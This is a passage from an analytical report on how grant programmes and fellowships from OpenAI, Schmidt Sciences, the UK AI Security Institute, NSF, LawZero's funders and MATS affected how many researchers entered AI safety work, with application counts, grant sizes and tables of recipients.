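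In early 2022 the Future Fund had plenty of money and was disappointed by how few new founders applied. Eighteen months later, the Long-Term Future Fund couldn't afford to support some trained applicants it wanted to fund. The two funds were looking for somewhat different people, so this wasn't a complete reversal. But if money mostly lets people act on an interest they already have, one would expect more of them to go unfunded when funding falls and interest doesn't. If money had been creating the interest, applications should have dropped once grants became harder to get, unless ChatGPT was creating new interest at the same time.

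The queue of applicants is weaker evidence against the view that money follows interest, because some of them may have entered the field anyway, through a doctorate or a job at an AI company. The Long-Term Future Fund said in 2023 that it was evaluating its past training grants. Those evaluations could show how well its grantees did, but not how many other applicants stayed out of the field because of the shortage.

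## Eric Schmidt's money and the recruitment of academic laboratories

In December 2023, three months after the worst of the Long-Term Future Fund's shortage, OpenAI offered $10 million to outside researchers for work on controlling AI systems more capable than people. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, contributed part of the money, apparently at least half. His foundation, Schmidt Sciences, later started its own safety programme. In both cases the funders wanted more academics to work on AI safety, and OpenAI explicitly invited people who had never done so.

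### The Superalignment Fast Grants

The money came through OpenAI's "superalignment" team, which studied how to keep superhuman AI systems doing what people intend. OpenAI said in *Superalignment Fast Grants* that applicants needed no experience in this work. University laboratories, nonprofits and individual researchers could apply for between $100,000 and $2 million. A graduate student could get $150,000 for one year, half as a stipend and half for computing power and other research costs. Northwestern University told its researchers that the closing date was 18 February 2024, and OpenAI promised to reply within four weeks of the closing date.

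The $75,000 stipend was nearly twice the annual amount Open Philanthropy had offered its doctoral fellows in 2021, but it lasted only one year. OpenAI hoped to give the computing money directly to students, so that they, rather than their universities, would decide how to use it. That would have helped students whose supervisors had other plans. Grantees had few obligations beyond sending a short email every quarter and making their results public. The people OpenAI credited on the announcement included Leopold Aschenbrenner, previously of the FTX Future Fund, which had also used simple applications and quick decisions.

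OpenAI received 2,700 proposals and funded 50 of them, or 1.9%, according to the University of Virginia. If it spent the full $10 million, the average grant was $200,000. At the $100,000 minimum per grant, the requests would have totalled at least $270 million. To keep its four-week promise, OpenAI would have had to assess about 96 proposals a day. At that pace, reviewers may well have favoured people whose earlier work was obviously relevant, regardless of the rules on experience.

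In May 2024, about two months after the decisions were due, the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left OpenAI and the company disbanded the team. At least some of the grants survived, and the University of Oxford's *Oxford Engineers Secure Prestigious OpenAI Grant for AI research* (2024) announced one that November. But OpenAI seems never to have held a second round or published a list of winners. It had hoped to continue the student fellowship after the first year, and students who had counted on that presumably had to look for other funding. The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship* describes a new pilot for outside researchers, which started only in September 2026.

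The few publicly known winners had different starting points. Yu Meng, an assistant professor at Virginia, received $200,000 to study how AI systems can learn from incomplete, ambiguous or inconsistently labelled data. This fits one of OpenAI's chosen topics, whether a strong AI model can learn well from a weaker supervisor, because bad labels are a form of weak supervision. But bad labels are also an old problem in machine learning, so it is hard to tell from the outside how much the grant changed what Meng worked on.

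The Oxford proposal centered on a plan by Constantin Venhoff, a doctoral student, to study the internal reasoning of language models, and the grant was to pay for him to carry it out. The lead applicant was Philip Torr, a professor of computer vision and machine learning whose group already did some safety research. The money let a student act on his interest, and Torr's name and laboratory probably helped him get the grant.

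A third grant appears in the acknowledgements of *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024), where one author thanks both Stanford Data Science and OpenAI's programme. Three cases out of 50 are too few to estimate what share of the winners were newcomers.

### What 2,700 proposals prove

The grant terms alone would have attracted many people, so the number of proposals is weaker evidence of interest in AI safety than it appears. Someone who expected a one-in-ten chance of winning $200,000 would have valued an application at $20,000, which is good pay for a few days' writing. At the actual odds, an application was worth about $3,700. OpenAI also let researchers join several proposals, so the total may overstate the number of people who applied.

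Generous funding calls attract many applicants in other fields too. Marine Technology News' *Schmidt Sciences Awards Over $3m to Study AI's Impact on Jobs* (2026) reports that more than 300 people applied for 19 awards of up to $200,000 each in a programme for labour economists. Machine learning has far more researchers than labour economics, and many were already working on topics that OpenAI listed, such as interpretability and resistance to misleading inputs.

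Some applicants may have cared more about OpenAI than about the subject or the money. The company offered winners an online discussion group with its researchers and planned office hours, which would have appealed to students who hoped to work there. The call also came a year after ChatGPT's release, so it reached people who were already curious about the technology.

The response still suggests that the subject's reputation had improved. OpenAI received about nine times as many proposals as the Future of Life Institute had applicants in 2015. By 2024, large numbers of researchers were willing to put their names to a proposal about superhuman AI, something many of their colleagues would once have thought eccentric.

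As with the earlier programmes, the later careers of unsuccessful applicants would be better evidence. If the 2,650 rejected proposals each had a different lead researcher, and 10% of those researchers went into full-time safety research anyway, that would be 265 entrants, more than five times the number of funded projects. The grants would then look like a small part of the field's growth. If almost none of them did, either OpenAI had turned away people who needed the money or the applicants had never been serious about safety research. Their next applications would help show which. Those who took the same idea to another safety funder were probably serious, while those who removed the word "alignment" and applied to a general science funder had probably relabelled other work as safety research.

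### Schmidt Sciences' first 27 projects

Schmidt Sciences initially defined its subject in a way that would have suited many academics with no interest in superhuman AI. In its draft research agenda, *SAFE-AI* (2024), the organization noted that "AI safety" was not well defined and mainly sought better science for testing language models. It ruled out research on catastrophic risks, including AI systems' ability to carry out cyberattacks or copy themselves. It also ruled out red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave.

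In February 2025 Schmidt Sciences announced the first 27 projects, which shared $10 million, an average of about $370,000 each. In *New $10 Million AI Safety Science Program Launched for Foundational Research* (2025), it said that the programme would draw on "underutilized academic expertise" and that university researchers lacked the resources to contribute effectively. The Center for AI Safety therefore provided computing power, and OpenAI gave access to its models.

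The awards did not strictly follow the draft agenda. According to Adams (2025) in *CS professors Daniel Kang and Bo Li join Schmidt Sciences AI Safety Science Program*, Kang planned to measure how well AI agents could carry out complex cyberattacks, and Li planned to build a test environment that used red-teaming algorithms. The foundation had evidently become more flexible and could fund some work closer to the usual concerns of AI safety.

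Other projects show how hard it is to decide what counts as AI safety research. Two of the titles in Schmidt Sciences' *Advancing the Fundamental Science of Trustworthy AI* concern contamination, which happens when a model has already seen the test questions during training. Safety testers need to know about contamination because it may make a dangerous model look safe, but a company that only wants to know which model is best at mathematics needs to know about it too.

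### How new were the recipients?

Granted AI lists the lead researchers for 25 of the 27 projects. The table covers ten of these researchers whose earlier work is documented by the foundation, a university or a publication. "Yes" means the person had, before February 2025, co-written a paper on preventing harm from AI systems or led an organisation that does such research. "Related" means earlier work on the security or limits of AI.

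| Lead researcher | Earlier work | Safety record before the award? |
|---|---|---|
| Sanjeev Arora, Princeton | Theory of which problems computers can solve efficiently | None mentioned in his profile |
| Yoshua Bengio, Mila | 2024 article in *Science* on managing extreme AI risks | Yes |
| Adam Gleave, FAR.AI | Head of a nonprofit that does safety research | Yes |
| Tatsunori Hashimoto, Stanford | 2023 paper on finding the risks of AI agents in a simulated environment | Yes |
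| Daniel Kang, Illinois | Research exposing security weaknesses in AI | Related |
| Mykel Kochenderfer, Stanford | *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* | Yes |
| Zico Kolter, Carnegie Mellon | 2019 paper on guaranteeing that small changes to an input won't fool a classifier | Yes |
| Sanmi Koyejo, Stanford | *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* | Yes |
| Arvind Narayanan, Princeton | *AI Snake Oil*, a book on exaggerated claims about AI | Related |
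| Dawn Song, Berkeley | The same *Science* article as Bengio | Yes |

Seven of the ten winners had already done safety research, two had done related work, and Arora's profile mentions neither, so at most three were new to the subject. Schmidt Sciences had cited papers by Hashimoto and Kolter in its draft agenda, so it was partly asking for more of the work some eventual winners had already done.

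The sample is small and far from random. Well-known researchers are easier to trace, so the other 17 projects may well have included more newcomers. A short profile can also omit papers, so even Arora may have had earlier experience. On the other hand, the two 2024 publications in the table had many authors, and a professor can contribute to such a paper without making safety their main subject. Some of the seven may therefore have entered the field only after the award, if at all.

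Arora's project is an example of the short move into safety research that a grant can encourage. Red-teaming gives a lower limit on a model's danger, because the worst behaviour testers have found may not be the worst the model can do. Arora wanted to estimate an upper limit. According to Schmidt Sciences' *Sanjeev Arora*, the project builds on theories of how language models acquire skills and how much they know about their own abilities. It applies ideas from outside the field to a new question about safety, which is what a funder would hope for from an established theorist.

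The list also shows that Huan Sun, a professor at Ohio State, was already leading one of Schmidt's projects seven months before Sun's two Open Philanthropy grants were announced in September 2025. Those grants therefore can't be what first drew Sun to the subject, and crediting each funder with one new researcher would count Sun twice.

This overlap is unsurprising because the foundation's advisory board included a programme officer from Open Philanthropy and the manager of the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund. Such advisers can help a new donor avoid relabelled proposals, but they are also likely to recognise the people their own organisations fund.

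### Larger grants and a narrower subject

In March 2025, Schmidt Sciences issued its second call, *Safety in the Inference-Time Compute Paradigm*, for research on reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer. It offered up to $500,000 for projects of 12 to 18 months. Initial applications were limited to 500 words, but finalists had to write a full proposal, and reviewers considered their track record. OpenAI had released the first widely known reasoning model only six months earlier, so experienced safety researchers had less of an advantage over newcomers than usual.

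The foundation lists 20 projects from this call, with a combined cost of at most $10 million. Aylin Caliskan of the University of Washington received $300,000 to study whether language models, like people, reason towards conclusions they favour, according to Tech Policy Lab's *Co-Director receives Schmidt Sciences award* (2026). UT Austin's *Wang Receives Science of Trustworthy AI Grant* describes a project to remove sensitive information from a model's reasoning as well as its answers. Vasilis Syrgkanis of Stanford University planned to work with Andrew Ilyas of Carnegie Mellon on making models' explanations match how they reach their answers, according to the university's *Vasilis Syrgkanis receives Schmidt Sciences Science of Trustworthy AI award*.

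By 2026 Schmidt Sciences had renamed its programme the Science of Trustworthy AI, dropping the word "safety", although the research had moved closer to the field's central concerns. The programme sought proposals on why AI systems learn goals their developers didn't intend, and how people could oversee systems whose work they can't check. It offered grants in two tiers, one up to $1 million and the other from $1 million to $5 million or more, with applications due on 17 May and decisions that summer. *Request for Proposals, AI Interpretability (2026)* describes a separate pilot that offered $300,000 to $1 million for ways to detect and reduce deceptive behaviour in AI models. The foundation also joined Google DeepMind and others in a funding call on interacting AI agents, and it contributes to the UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project.

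For the larger tier, the foundation gave priority to projects that were "demonstrably a primary focus" for their leaders. This condition comes unusually close to paying researchers to enter the field. A professor can run a $370,000 project alongside a dozen others, but would find it harder to call a $5 million project a sideline. Yet the condition also favours people who already work mainly on safety. They were also likely to hear about the call, since it appeared on LessWrong, a forum that many of them read.

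Schmidt Sciences' grants offer newcomers less security than their size suggests. The foundation pays for long projects through a series of one-year gifts and doesn't guarantee the later ones, according to its *Science of Trustworthy AI Program Frequently Asked Questions* (2026). One questioner pointed out that laboratories might then be able to offer postdoctoral researchers only one-year contracts. The foundation will pay several years in advance where a university's rules or the law, as in France, require it. Elsewhere, a professor who hires a doctoral student takes on much of the risk that the money will stop, as the Future of Life Institute's grantees did in 2015. The foundation also caps overheads at 10%, below the institute's 15%, which gives universities less reason to encourage their staff to apply.

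Schmidt also funds safety researchers through AI2050, a fellowship for work on making AI benefit society. Schmidt Sciences (2025) announced 28 fellows who could receive more than $18 million, but safer AI was only one theme, alongside subjects such as biology and medicine. Adding the whole sum to the $10 million for the first 27 safety projects would nearly triple the apparent spending on safety. Torr was among the 2025 fellows, and Oxford Sparks' *Two Oxford researchers selected for a 2025 Schmidt Sciences AI2050 Research Fellowship* (2025) lists AI safety as one of several research interests. *Adam Gleave Named Schmidt Sciences AI2050 Early Career Fellow* reports that Gleave also won a fellowship, to look for hidden objectives in AI models. Gleave was already running a safety organisation and Torr's group already had its Fast Grant, so the fellowships added to their resources but did not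 bring either of them into the field.

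## Government programmes in Britain, the United States and Canada

In July 2025, the UK government's AI Security Institute opened a grant competition called the Alignment Project. Foundations and companies helped to pay for it, and Schmidt Sciences was an early backer. Most government programmes for AI safety research began after ChatGPT's release, too late to start the field, but they could still have brought in people whom private donors had missed.

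### The Alignment Project

The competition began with a little over £15 million. Applicants could ask for between £50,000 and £1 million. The institute also offered computing power from Amazon, worth up to £5 million according to Boston University's *Andrea Lincoln appointed to expert advisory board* (2025). Companies could seek venture capital instead of a grant.

*The Alignment Project*, the UK government's call for proposals, invited people who were "just beginning to explore" the subject. It argued that progress would depend on researchers from many fields who "may have never considered this topic before". The institute chose advisers whom such people might know, including Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer who won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, and Marcelo Mattar, who studies psychology and neuroscience at New York University.

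Each shortlisted applicant also worked for three or four weeks with a "research sponsor", a member of the institute's staff who advised on the research question, methods and budget. An economist with a useful technique may not know which problems in AI alignment it could solve, and a few conversations with a specialist can save months of reading. Open Philanthropy had talked to professors in much the same way before making its early grants.

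According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, more than 800 applications came from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The institute shortlisted 101 and funded 60. The success rate was therefore at most 7.5%, compared with 1.9% for OpenAI's Fast Grants and about 12% for the 2015 competition. The winners came from eight countries.

Extra money made many of these awards possible. In February 2026 the institute announced another £12 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, which raised the total to £27 million. At an average of about £450,000 per award, the original £15 million would have paid for only 33 projects, and OpenAI's contribution was enough for about 12. OpenAI said that its money paid for additional projects the institute had already vetted and did not affect the selection, according to Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5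 million to independent AI alignment research fund*.

### Who could apply

The Alignment Project's terms suited people who already had research jobs. In *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025), the UK AI Security Institute told applicants that project leaders needed an employment contract with the host organisation, so most doctoral students could join only as collaborators. The institute said it would try to find hosts for independent researchers. It was less likely to approve career changers with little research experience unless they had evidence of successful work in the field. Grants could not pay for training, because the institute expected teams to have the necessary skills already.

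The institute was therefore looking mainly for experienced researchers who were new to alignment. Myers found that it took a lot of money to move such researchers to new topics at the NIH. The Alignment Project made the move easier by letting them apply their existing methods to a new problem.

The institute's funding terms made hiring harder. It recommended that projects last four to six months if it funded them directly and six to 24 months in the programme generally, while a doctorate can take four years. It normally paid monthly in arrears, so the university had to cover wages first. If the lead researcher moved to another university, the funding agreement ended. Applicants complained that projects were supposed to start within two weeks of signing the agreement, which left no time to recruit anyone. The institute replied that applicants could allow for recruitment in their timetables.

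### How many winners were new to the subject?

The institute's announcements don't give the number of newcomers among the 60 winners, but they and one winner's employer describe four of the awards:

- Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are economists who study how rules and information affect people's choices. They plan to apply this work to AI systems.
- Eva Silverstein, a theoretical physicist at Stanford, and her colleague Surya Ganguli want to make the training of AI models more predictable.
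- LawZero, a nonprofit that Yoshua Bengio founded to build safer AI, won a grant for its main project.
- Sahar Abdelnabi, Maksym Andriushchenko and Jonas Geiping of the ELLIS Institute in Tübingen, Germany, will study whether AI models can tell when someone is testing them. All three already worked on the safety or security of AI models.

The first two teams look like the outsiders the institute wanted. But the institute chose three of these examples to show the range of its awards, so newcomers are probably over-represented. The examples therefore don't show that half of the 60 projects came from people new to the field.

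The economists' project shows how researchers can apply their existing expertise to a new subject. Economists have long studied how to design rules that produce good results even when people pursue their own interests. Bergemann and Morris will study how this changes when one of the participants is an AI system that adapts to its users over time. They will also study "memory design". Unlike an employee, an AI system can be built to forget a conversation, which gives its designer a way to influence behaviour that economists have rarely had to consider.

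Silverstein and Ganguli's project is harder to classify. It will test a training method that Silverstein had already developed with another researcher. Anyone who trains large models would like the results to be more predictable, and an AI company might have paid for some of the same experiments. The team will also examine whether the method can steer training away from misaligned solutions. That part is clearly safety research, but an outsider can't tell how much of the money will go to it.

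Well-known professors may also spend only part of their time on these projects. The effect on entry is clearer in Tübingen, where the grant will pay five researchers to work full time for two years, according to the ELLIS Institute. The largest grants were £1 million, so each researcher costs at most £100,000 a year. At that price, £27 million would pay for 135 people for two years. The number of new entrants is probably lower because some projects need expensive computing or senior staff, and some of the people funded were already doing safety research.

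The 41 shortlisted applicants who did not win would make a good comparison group, since they passed the same first assessment as the winners and received the same advice. The institute requires a final report from each grantee, but those reports will not cover the other 41.

One of the awards also raises a question of independence, because it went to an organisation founded by Bengio, who sat on the programme's advisory board. The institute said it would take conflicts of interest into account, and a separate selection board made the final decisions. Still, the grant supported someone who was already a leading figure in the field.

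### The second round

In February 2026 the British government announced in *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* that a second round of the Alignment Project would open that summer. The UK AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas*, which lists the programme's topics, gave the same date. But the institute later said in *The Alignment Project* that applications were closed and that it was "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026", though it expected to offer other academic grants.

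The notice gave no reason. The institute as a whole was probably not short of money, since in October the government announced another £120 million for it to spend on testing, research and technical standards, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026). But money spent on the institute's own staff would do little for mathematicians elsewhere who want grants.

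The change matters most to people who were close to entering the field. The institute had told unsuccessful applicants that they could revise their proposals and try again. Some of the roughly 740 rejected proposals will have come from people who were waiting to reapply in the summer, and a professor with other projects can't keep a new one on hold indefinitely.

### Other British programmes

The UK AI Security Institute announced its first grant scheme, the Systemic Safety Grants, at an international AI summit in Seoul in 2024. The grants aimed to protect services such as hospitals and financial markets from AI failures. According to the institute's *Strengthening AI Resilience*, more than 300 applicants competed for awards of up to £200,000. Over 150 outside reviewers helped to cut the list to 82, and 20 applicants won grants worth at most £4 million in total.

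About five of the 20 projects appear, from their titles and the institute's summary, to study how AI systems make decisions or behave towards one another. Most of the rest concern the use of AI in settings such as courts, local government and dangerous industries, or the protection of private data. These subjects suit a programme on society's resilience, but a lawyer who studies AI in the courts has not necessarily entered technical safety research, so counting all 20 teams as new safety researchers would exaggerate the scheme's effect.

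Some of the projects did bring together people from distant fields. Nick Hawes, a roboticist at Oxford, worked with the philosopher Ruth Chang on how AI should handle hard choices. Chang, too, brought an existing idea to AI without having to become a programmer. She has long argued that two options can be comparable even when neither is better and they are not exactly equal. An AI system that scores every option on a single scale can't represent such a case.

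Philip Torr, another winner, also had grants from OpenAI and Schmidt Sciences. Applicants also overlapped between programmes. In March 2025 the institute opened a Challenge Fund, with grants of £50,000 to £200,000. It later encouraged unsuccessful applicants to this fund and to the Systemic Safety Grants to try the Alignment Project, so adding up the applications to all three would count some people more than once.

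The Challenge Fund also asked for research that "would not otherwise occur without this funding", according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Grants*. This is the right condition for a funder that wants to attract people who would not otherwise enter the field, but applicants know which answer will help them win. A similar rule in the 2015 competition seems not to have kept out relabelled work.

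Another British agency, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), pays for ambitious research that may well fail. Its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme, which began funding teams in 2024, aims to give mathematical guarantees about what an AI system will do. Researchers describe the part of the world in which the system will act, state which outcomes are unacceptable, and then look for a proof that the system will keep the risk of those outcomes below a set limit.

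This goal requires people who had rarely worked on AI safety before. ARIA's *Funded projects* mentions experts in category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics that studies how structures relate to one another, and in formal verification, the practice of proving that a system meets its specification. Category theory has few practical applications, so a large programme like this is a rare source of money for its researchers. They seem more likely to have come because of the funding than machine learning researchers, who had many other offers. People in formal verification already did work closer to AI safety and had more opportunity to continue it under a new name.

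### The American programme and Open Philanthropy

The US National Science Foundation (NSF) opened its Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme in early 2023. It offered $20 million over two years for research on making systems that contain machine learning behave safely, including in situations their designers had not foreseen. Open Philanthropy contributed $5 million of this, and the government provided the rest.

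ChatGPT probably didn't prompt the programme. It appeared within a few months of ChatGPT's release, and government agencies usually take longer than that to plan a new competition and agree terms with a private partner. A private donor that had supported the subject since 2015 helped to pay for the government's entry into the field. Besides the extra $15 million, the donor gained the benefit of the NSF's own reviewers and its standing in universities, which no new foundation can match.

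The NSF also reached people who were unlikely to read LessWrong or apply to a foundation linked with effective altruism. But many of them already worked on the reliability of robots, vehicles and other machines. The programme's subject was broad enough for them to apply with only small changes to their plans, so some of the growth probably came from researchers describing similar work as safety research.

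### Canada's institute and LawZero

Canada set up an AI safety institute in November 2024, with C$50 million over five years. The institute funds research in two ways (Government of Canada, 2025). University researchers propose their own projects through the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, a long-established science funder, and the National Research Council carries out projects that the government chooses. The first route is more likely to bring in academics, while the second may mostly reassign government scientists.

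The Canadian institute also gave C$1 million to Britain's Alignment Project, about 3% of the C$29 million the project had available at launch. Canada soon committed much more to a single organisation.

Bengio launched LawZero in Montreal in June 2025. It is trying to build what he calls Scientist AI, a system that would explain and predict events without having goals of its own. One use would be to check other AI systems' actions and stop dangerous ones. In the version the Alignment Project supports, one component proposes explanations and another checks them. The two communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning.

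LawZero's first funding came from donors. It started with $30 million and had more than $35 million by August 2025, when the Gates Foundation joined (Hemmadi, 2025, *Gates Foundation backs Bengio's LawZero for AI safety research*). Its other backers include Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences, the Future of Life Institute and Jaan Tallinn, all of whom had supported AI safety before. In February 2026 the Canadian government signed a letter of intent to support LawZero, which was then starting a campaign to raise enough money for more than 200 staff (Hemmadi, 2026, *Ottawa will back LawZero as Bengio's research lab seeks money to expand*).

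In September 2026 Canada and Germany promised LawZero up to C$300 million, roughly six times what donors had given it by August 2025 and six times the initial budget of Canada's own institute. BetaKit, a Canadian technology news site, reported that LawZero had "secured" the full amount, but LawZero (2026) described it as a maximum and did not give each country's share.

The sum is also a poor guide to how many people will enter the field. Divided among 200 staff, it would come to C$1.5 million each, but LawZero will spend some of it on a computing centre in Canada and an office in Berlin. Many of its researchers have links to Mila, the Montreal institute that Bengio also founded. Only those who had been working on other areas of AI would count as new entrants, since the rest would be moving from one safety job to another.

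The governments had reasons besides safety to fund LawZero. Both countries' ministers described it as a way to depend less on foreign technology. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Minister Solomon concludes visit to Germany to advance Canada's international AI partnerships* (2026) describes talks in November where they discussed LawZero alongside their support for Cohere, a company that sells AI models to businesses. LawZero therefore has supporters who may care little about the risks of advanced AI and could lose interest if another project promised more jobs or a more competitive national industry.

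### Did governments lead or follow?

Governments mostly began funding AI safety research after private donors, who had funded it since 2015, and after researchers' interest had risen. Most of the public programmes in the table had not yet funded any research when the number of safety papers rose most sharply, between 2023 and 2024.

| Programme | Start | Size | Known private money |
|---|---|---|---|
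| NSF Safe Learning-Enabled Systems | Early 2023 | $20 million | $5 million of the total |
| Safeguarded AI | 2024 | £59 million | None announced |
| Systemic Safety Grants | 2024 | Up to £4 million | None announced |
| Canadian AI Safety Institute | November 2024 | C$50 million | None announced |
| Alignment Project | July 2025 | £27 million by 2026 | At least £5.6 million of the total |
| Public funding for LawZero | September 2026 | Up to C$300 million | More than $35 million, given earlier |

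The Alignment Project can't have contributed to the growth in papers up to 2025, because it announced its winners in February 2026. Britain and the United States may have encouraged some of that growth by founding their institutes in 2023, which showed young researchers that officials took the subject seriously and might one day employ them. Nobody has measured that effect, and ChatGPT was also drawing people into the field that year.

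The roles of public and private funders also changed. At the NSF and LawZero, donors helped to establish the work and governments provided larger sums. With the Alignment Project, the British government organised the competition and then persuaded others to contribute. The amounts outside backers gave are not public, except for OpenAI's and Canada's contributions and Amazon's computing power, so the private share is uncertain. If OpenAI's £5.6 million were the only private money in the £27 million, private backers would have given 26 pence for each pound of public money. The true figure must be higher, because Microsoft, Anthropic, Amazon and several foundations also contributed.

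The British programme was briefly large even by the standards of private donors. In *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*, Transformer, a news site funded mainly by Open Philanthropy, estimated that Open Philanthropy had spent about $12 million on technical alignment and oversight projects in the previous year. The Alignment Project's first £15 million was worth about $20 million. But Open Philanthropy's 2025 call offered twice that, so the state had become an important funder without replacing private ones.

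Governments may have led in recruiting people from other subjects. Private programmes had recruited mostly from machine learning and from communities that already worried about AI, whereas the British programmes actively sought economists, cognitive scientists and pure mathematicians. Donors had supported such people before, including Lionel Levine, but on a smaller scale. The newcomers will add to the size of the field only if they stay after their grants, which typically last no more than two years.

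### Political risk

Public programmes can change quickly after a change of government. The American AI Safety Institute opened in 2023 as part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In February 2025, soon after Donald Trump returned to office, the institute's first director left, and news organisations reported that NIST was preparing to dismiss many staff who were on probation because they had recently been hired or promoted. In June the government renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

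Dismissals of this kind are especially damaging to a new research field. An institute little more than a year old has few long-serving employees, so a rule that makes recent hires the easiest to remove threatens much of its staff. It also discourages potential applicants, since someone with an offer from an AI company would need a strong reason to take a lower government salary for a job that might disappear within months.

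Britain also removed "safety" from its institute's name in February 2025, to emphasise crime and national security. Yet the institute opened the Challenge Fund the following month and the Alignment Project that summer. It has recruited more than 100 technical staff, including senior people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Many of these recruits presumably worked in the field already. The two cases suggest that a change of name does not reliably predict changes in jobs and grants.

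In 2025 the Trump administration cancelled more than 1,000 NSF grants, mainly those related to diversity and misinformation, and proposed cutting the agency's budget by more than half. Congress rejected most of the cut. The Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme had already held its planned competitions, so the people in AI safety most affected were probably those hoping for another round. A proposed cut can also discourage professors from making five-year commitments to students, even if it never takes effect.

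Politics can also increase budgets. Britain promised its institute the extra £120 million in October 2026, after OpenAI and Anthropic models were involved in security incidents during testing. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* links the decision to growing concern about such incidents. The same incidents may well draw researchers to AI safety regardless of government spending.

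## Paid training programmes for newcomers

Britain's Alignment Project would not pay for training, but newcomers can get funded training elsewhere. Many junior researchers take an introductory course, often from BlueDot Impact, and then spend a few months on a funded fellowship, mentored by an experienced researcher, before looking for a job. Some engineers also attend a bootcamp such as ARENA, which runs for four to five weeks in London and covers travel, accommodation and meals. The fellowship is usually a junior researcher's first full-time work in AI safety, so it is the best place to look for the effect of money on entry.

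### How MATS works

The largest of these fellowships is MATS, which began in the winter of 2021–22 as a small pilot for people nominated from BlueDot's course. One of them, Ryan Kidd, now helps to run it. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, a podcast interview from January 2026, Kidd said that 446 people had completed the programme. (MATS sponsors the podcast and the host has donated to MATS, so this was a friendly interview.)

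MATS fellows work full time for 10 to 12 weeks, mostly in Berkeley or London. In summer 2026 they each received a $15,000 stipend, up to $12,000 for computing, and free housing and meals. MATS will raise the stipend to $19,200 in summer 2027. Mentors come from companies such as Anthropic and Google DeepMind, from nonprofits and from the UK AI Security Institute. About three-quarters of fellows stay on for another six to twelve months. When MATS was asking other donors to help it expand, Kidd described it as well funded by Coefficient Giving.

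MATS is designed for people who are already interested in AI safety and need a mentor, an income and time, and it doesn't try to persuade others to care about the field. Kidd wrote that the programme favours "acceleration over conversion", because training a researcher takes a long time and many people drop out. In 2023 it required applicants to know about as much as someone who had finished an introductory course. By 2026 they also needed to have done some research of their own to have a realistic chance of getting in.

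### Seventeen applicants for each offer

Applications have grown much faster than places. The discussion of *AI safety undervalues founders*, an essay by someone who helped build up MATS, gives the acceptance rates for 2022 and 2025. The other figures come from MATS itself. *Satvik Golechha*, a profile of a former fellow, gives the figures for summer 2024, *Part C — Cross-cohort validation & discovery (7.0–10.0)* gives the number of applicants for winter 2024–25, and *B1 — How many applicants made it to each stage?* covers summer 2026.

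| Cohort | Applicants | Places | Applicants per place | Mentors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2022 | – | – | 3 | All who applied |
| Summer 2024 | – | About 90 | – | 40 |
| Winter 2024–25 | 878 | 80 planned | 11 | Chosen from 87 |
| Summer 2025 | – | – | 23 | – |
| Summer 2026 | 2,203 | 126 offers | 17 | About 100 |

In summer 2022 MATS accepted every researcher who offered to be a mentor, so it was probably short of mentors. Funding was easy to find that year until FTX failed. Suitable applicants may not have been plentiful either, since three applicants per place is a small number if many are unprepared.

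Two years later MATS had more willing mentors than it could use. The 87 who applied for winter 2024–25 asked for 223 fellows, nearly three times the number of places. MATS's money, staff, office space and standards for mentors now limited the size of the programme. It accepted only 27% of mentor applicants for winter 2026. Yet in late 2025 MATS concluded that the field's bottleneck was senior researchers. That could be consistent with a surplus of mentors, because far more people can advise a fellow for three months than can manage a permanent employee.

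By summer 2026, MATS clearly had no shortage of applicants. An AI screen removed about 10% of the 2,203 applicants, and a scoring system cut the rest to 804. Mentors then ranked 189 people, of whom 126 received offers and 63 went on a waiting list. There were about 17 applicants for each offer, but only 1.5 ranked candidates. The low number of ranked candidates could mean that suitable people were scarce, but a mentor with one or two places has little reason to rank ten candidates, and MATS designed the earlier cut to leave only as many applications as mentors could review.

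Some of the applicants below the cutoff were probably not much weaker than those above it. MATS's (2026) analysis of its own selection process found that the information in applications explained only 8% to 34% of the variation in mentors' later ratings of fellows, depending on the cohort. Scores on a coding test predicted who would get in but not how well they would do. Predictions usually look less accurate when they are tested only on people who were selected, so these results may understate how well MATS could separate strong from weak applicants. Still, MATS could probably have filled another 50 places with people who could do the work.

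The number of applicants overstates the number of new people. MATS's *B8 — Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* reports that 569 of those who applied for summer 2026, about 26%, had applied before. Evidently, they were still interested after being rejected or deciding not to take part, and had not found something they preferred. MATS had also recently started advertising, and applying for its next cohort took one to two hours.

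The size of the MATS stipend has had no obvious effect on applications. MATS cut it from $40 to $30 an hour before the winter 2023–24 programme, on the advice of former fellows, and applications kept rising. ChatGPT and the growth of the field could have hidden a small loss of applicants, but if MATS had been struggling to attract people, a 25% pay cut should have shown it. The stipend for summer 2027 works out at about $40 an hour again, but by then MATS will be competing with companies that pay their fellows much more.

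### What former fellows would have done otherwise

In early to mid 2024 MATS surveyed the alumni of its first four programmes and received 72 replies, a response rate of 46%. Of those who replied, 49% were working or interning in AI safety and another 29% were doing safety research independently, a total of 78%. About 85 people did not reply. The share of all alumni still in the field would be 36% if none of them were, and 90% if all of them were.

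About 30% of respondents (roughly 22 of 72) said they would have taken part without a stipend, so the stipend itself did not cause their entry. It may have mattered to the others, though many would have accepted less. Respondents placed more value on other things the programme paid for. 72% said that mentorship was the best part of MATS or a significant part of its value, and 82% said the same of the other fellows. A donor who funds a fellowship therefore pays for access to mentors and peers as well as a few months' living costs.

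MATS asked its winter 2023–24 fellows what they might have done instead of the fellowship, allowing several answers. It reports that 24% might have done independent alignment research without a mentor and 21% might have worked for a technology company outside the field. The fellowship could improve the work of those who would have done alignment research anyway, but it could not cause their entry. It is more likely to have caused entry among those who would otherwise have worked for a technology company, although some of them might have moved into safety research a year later.

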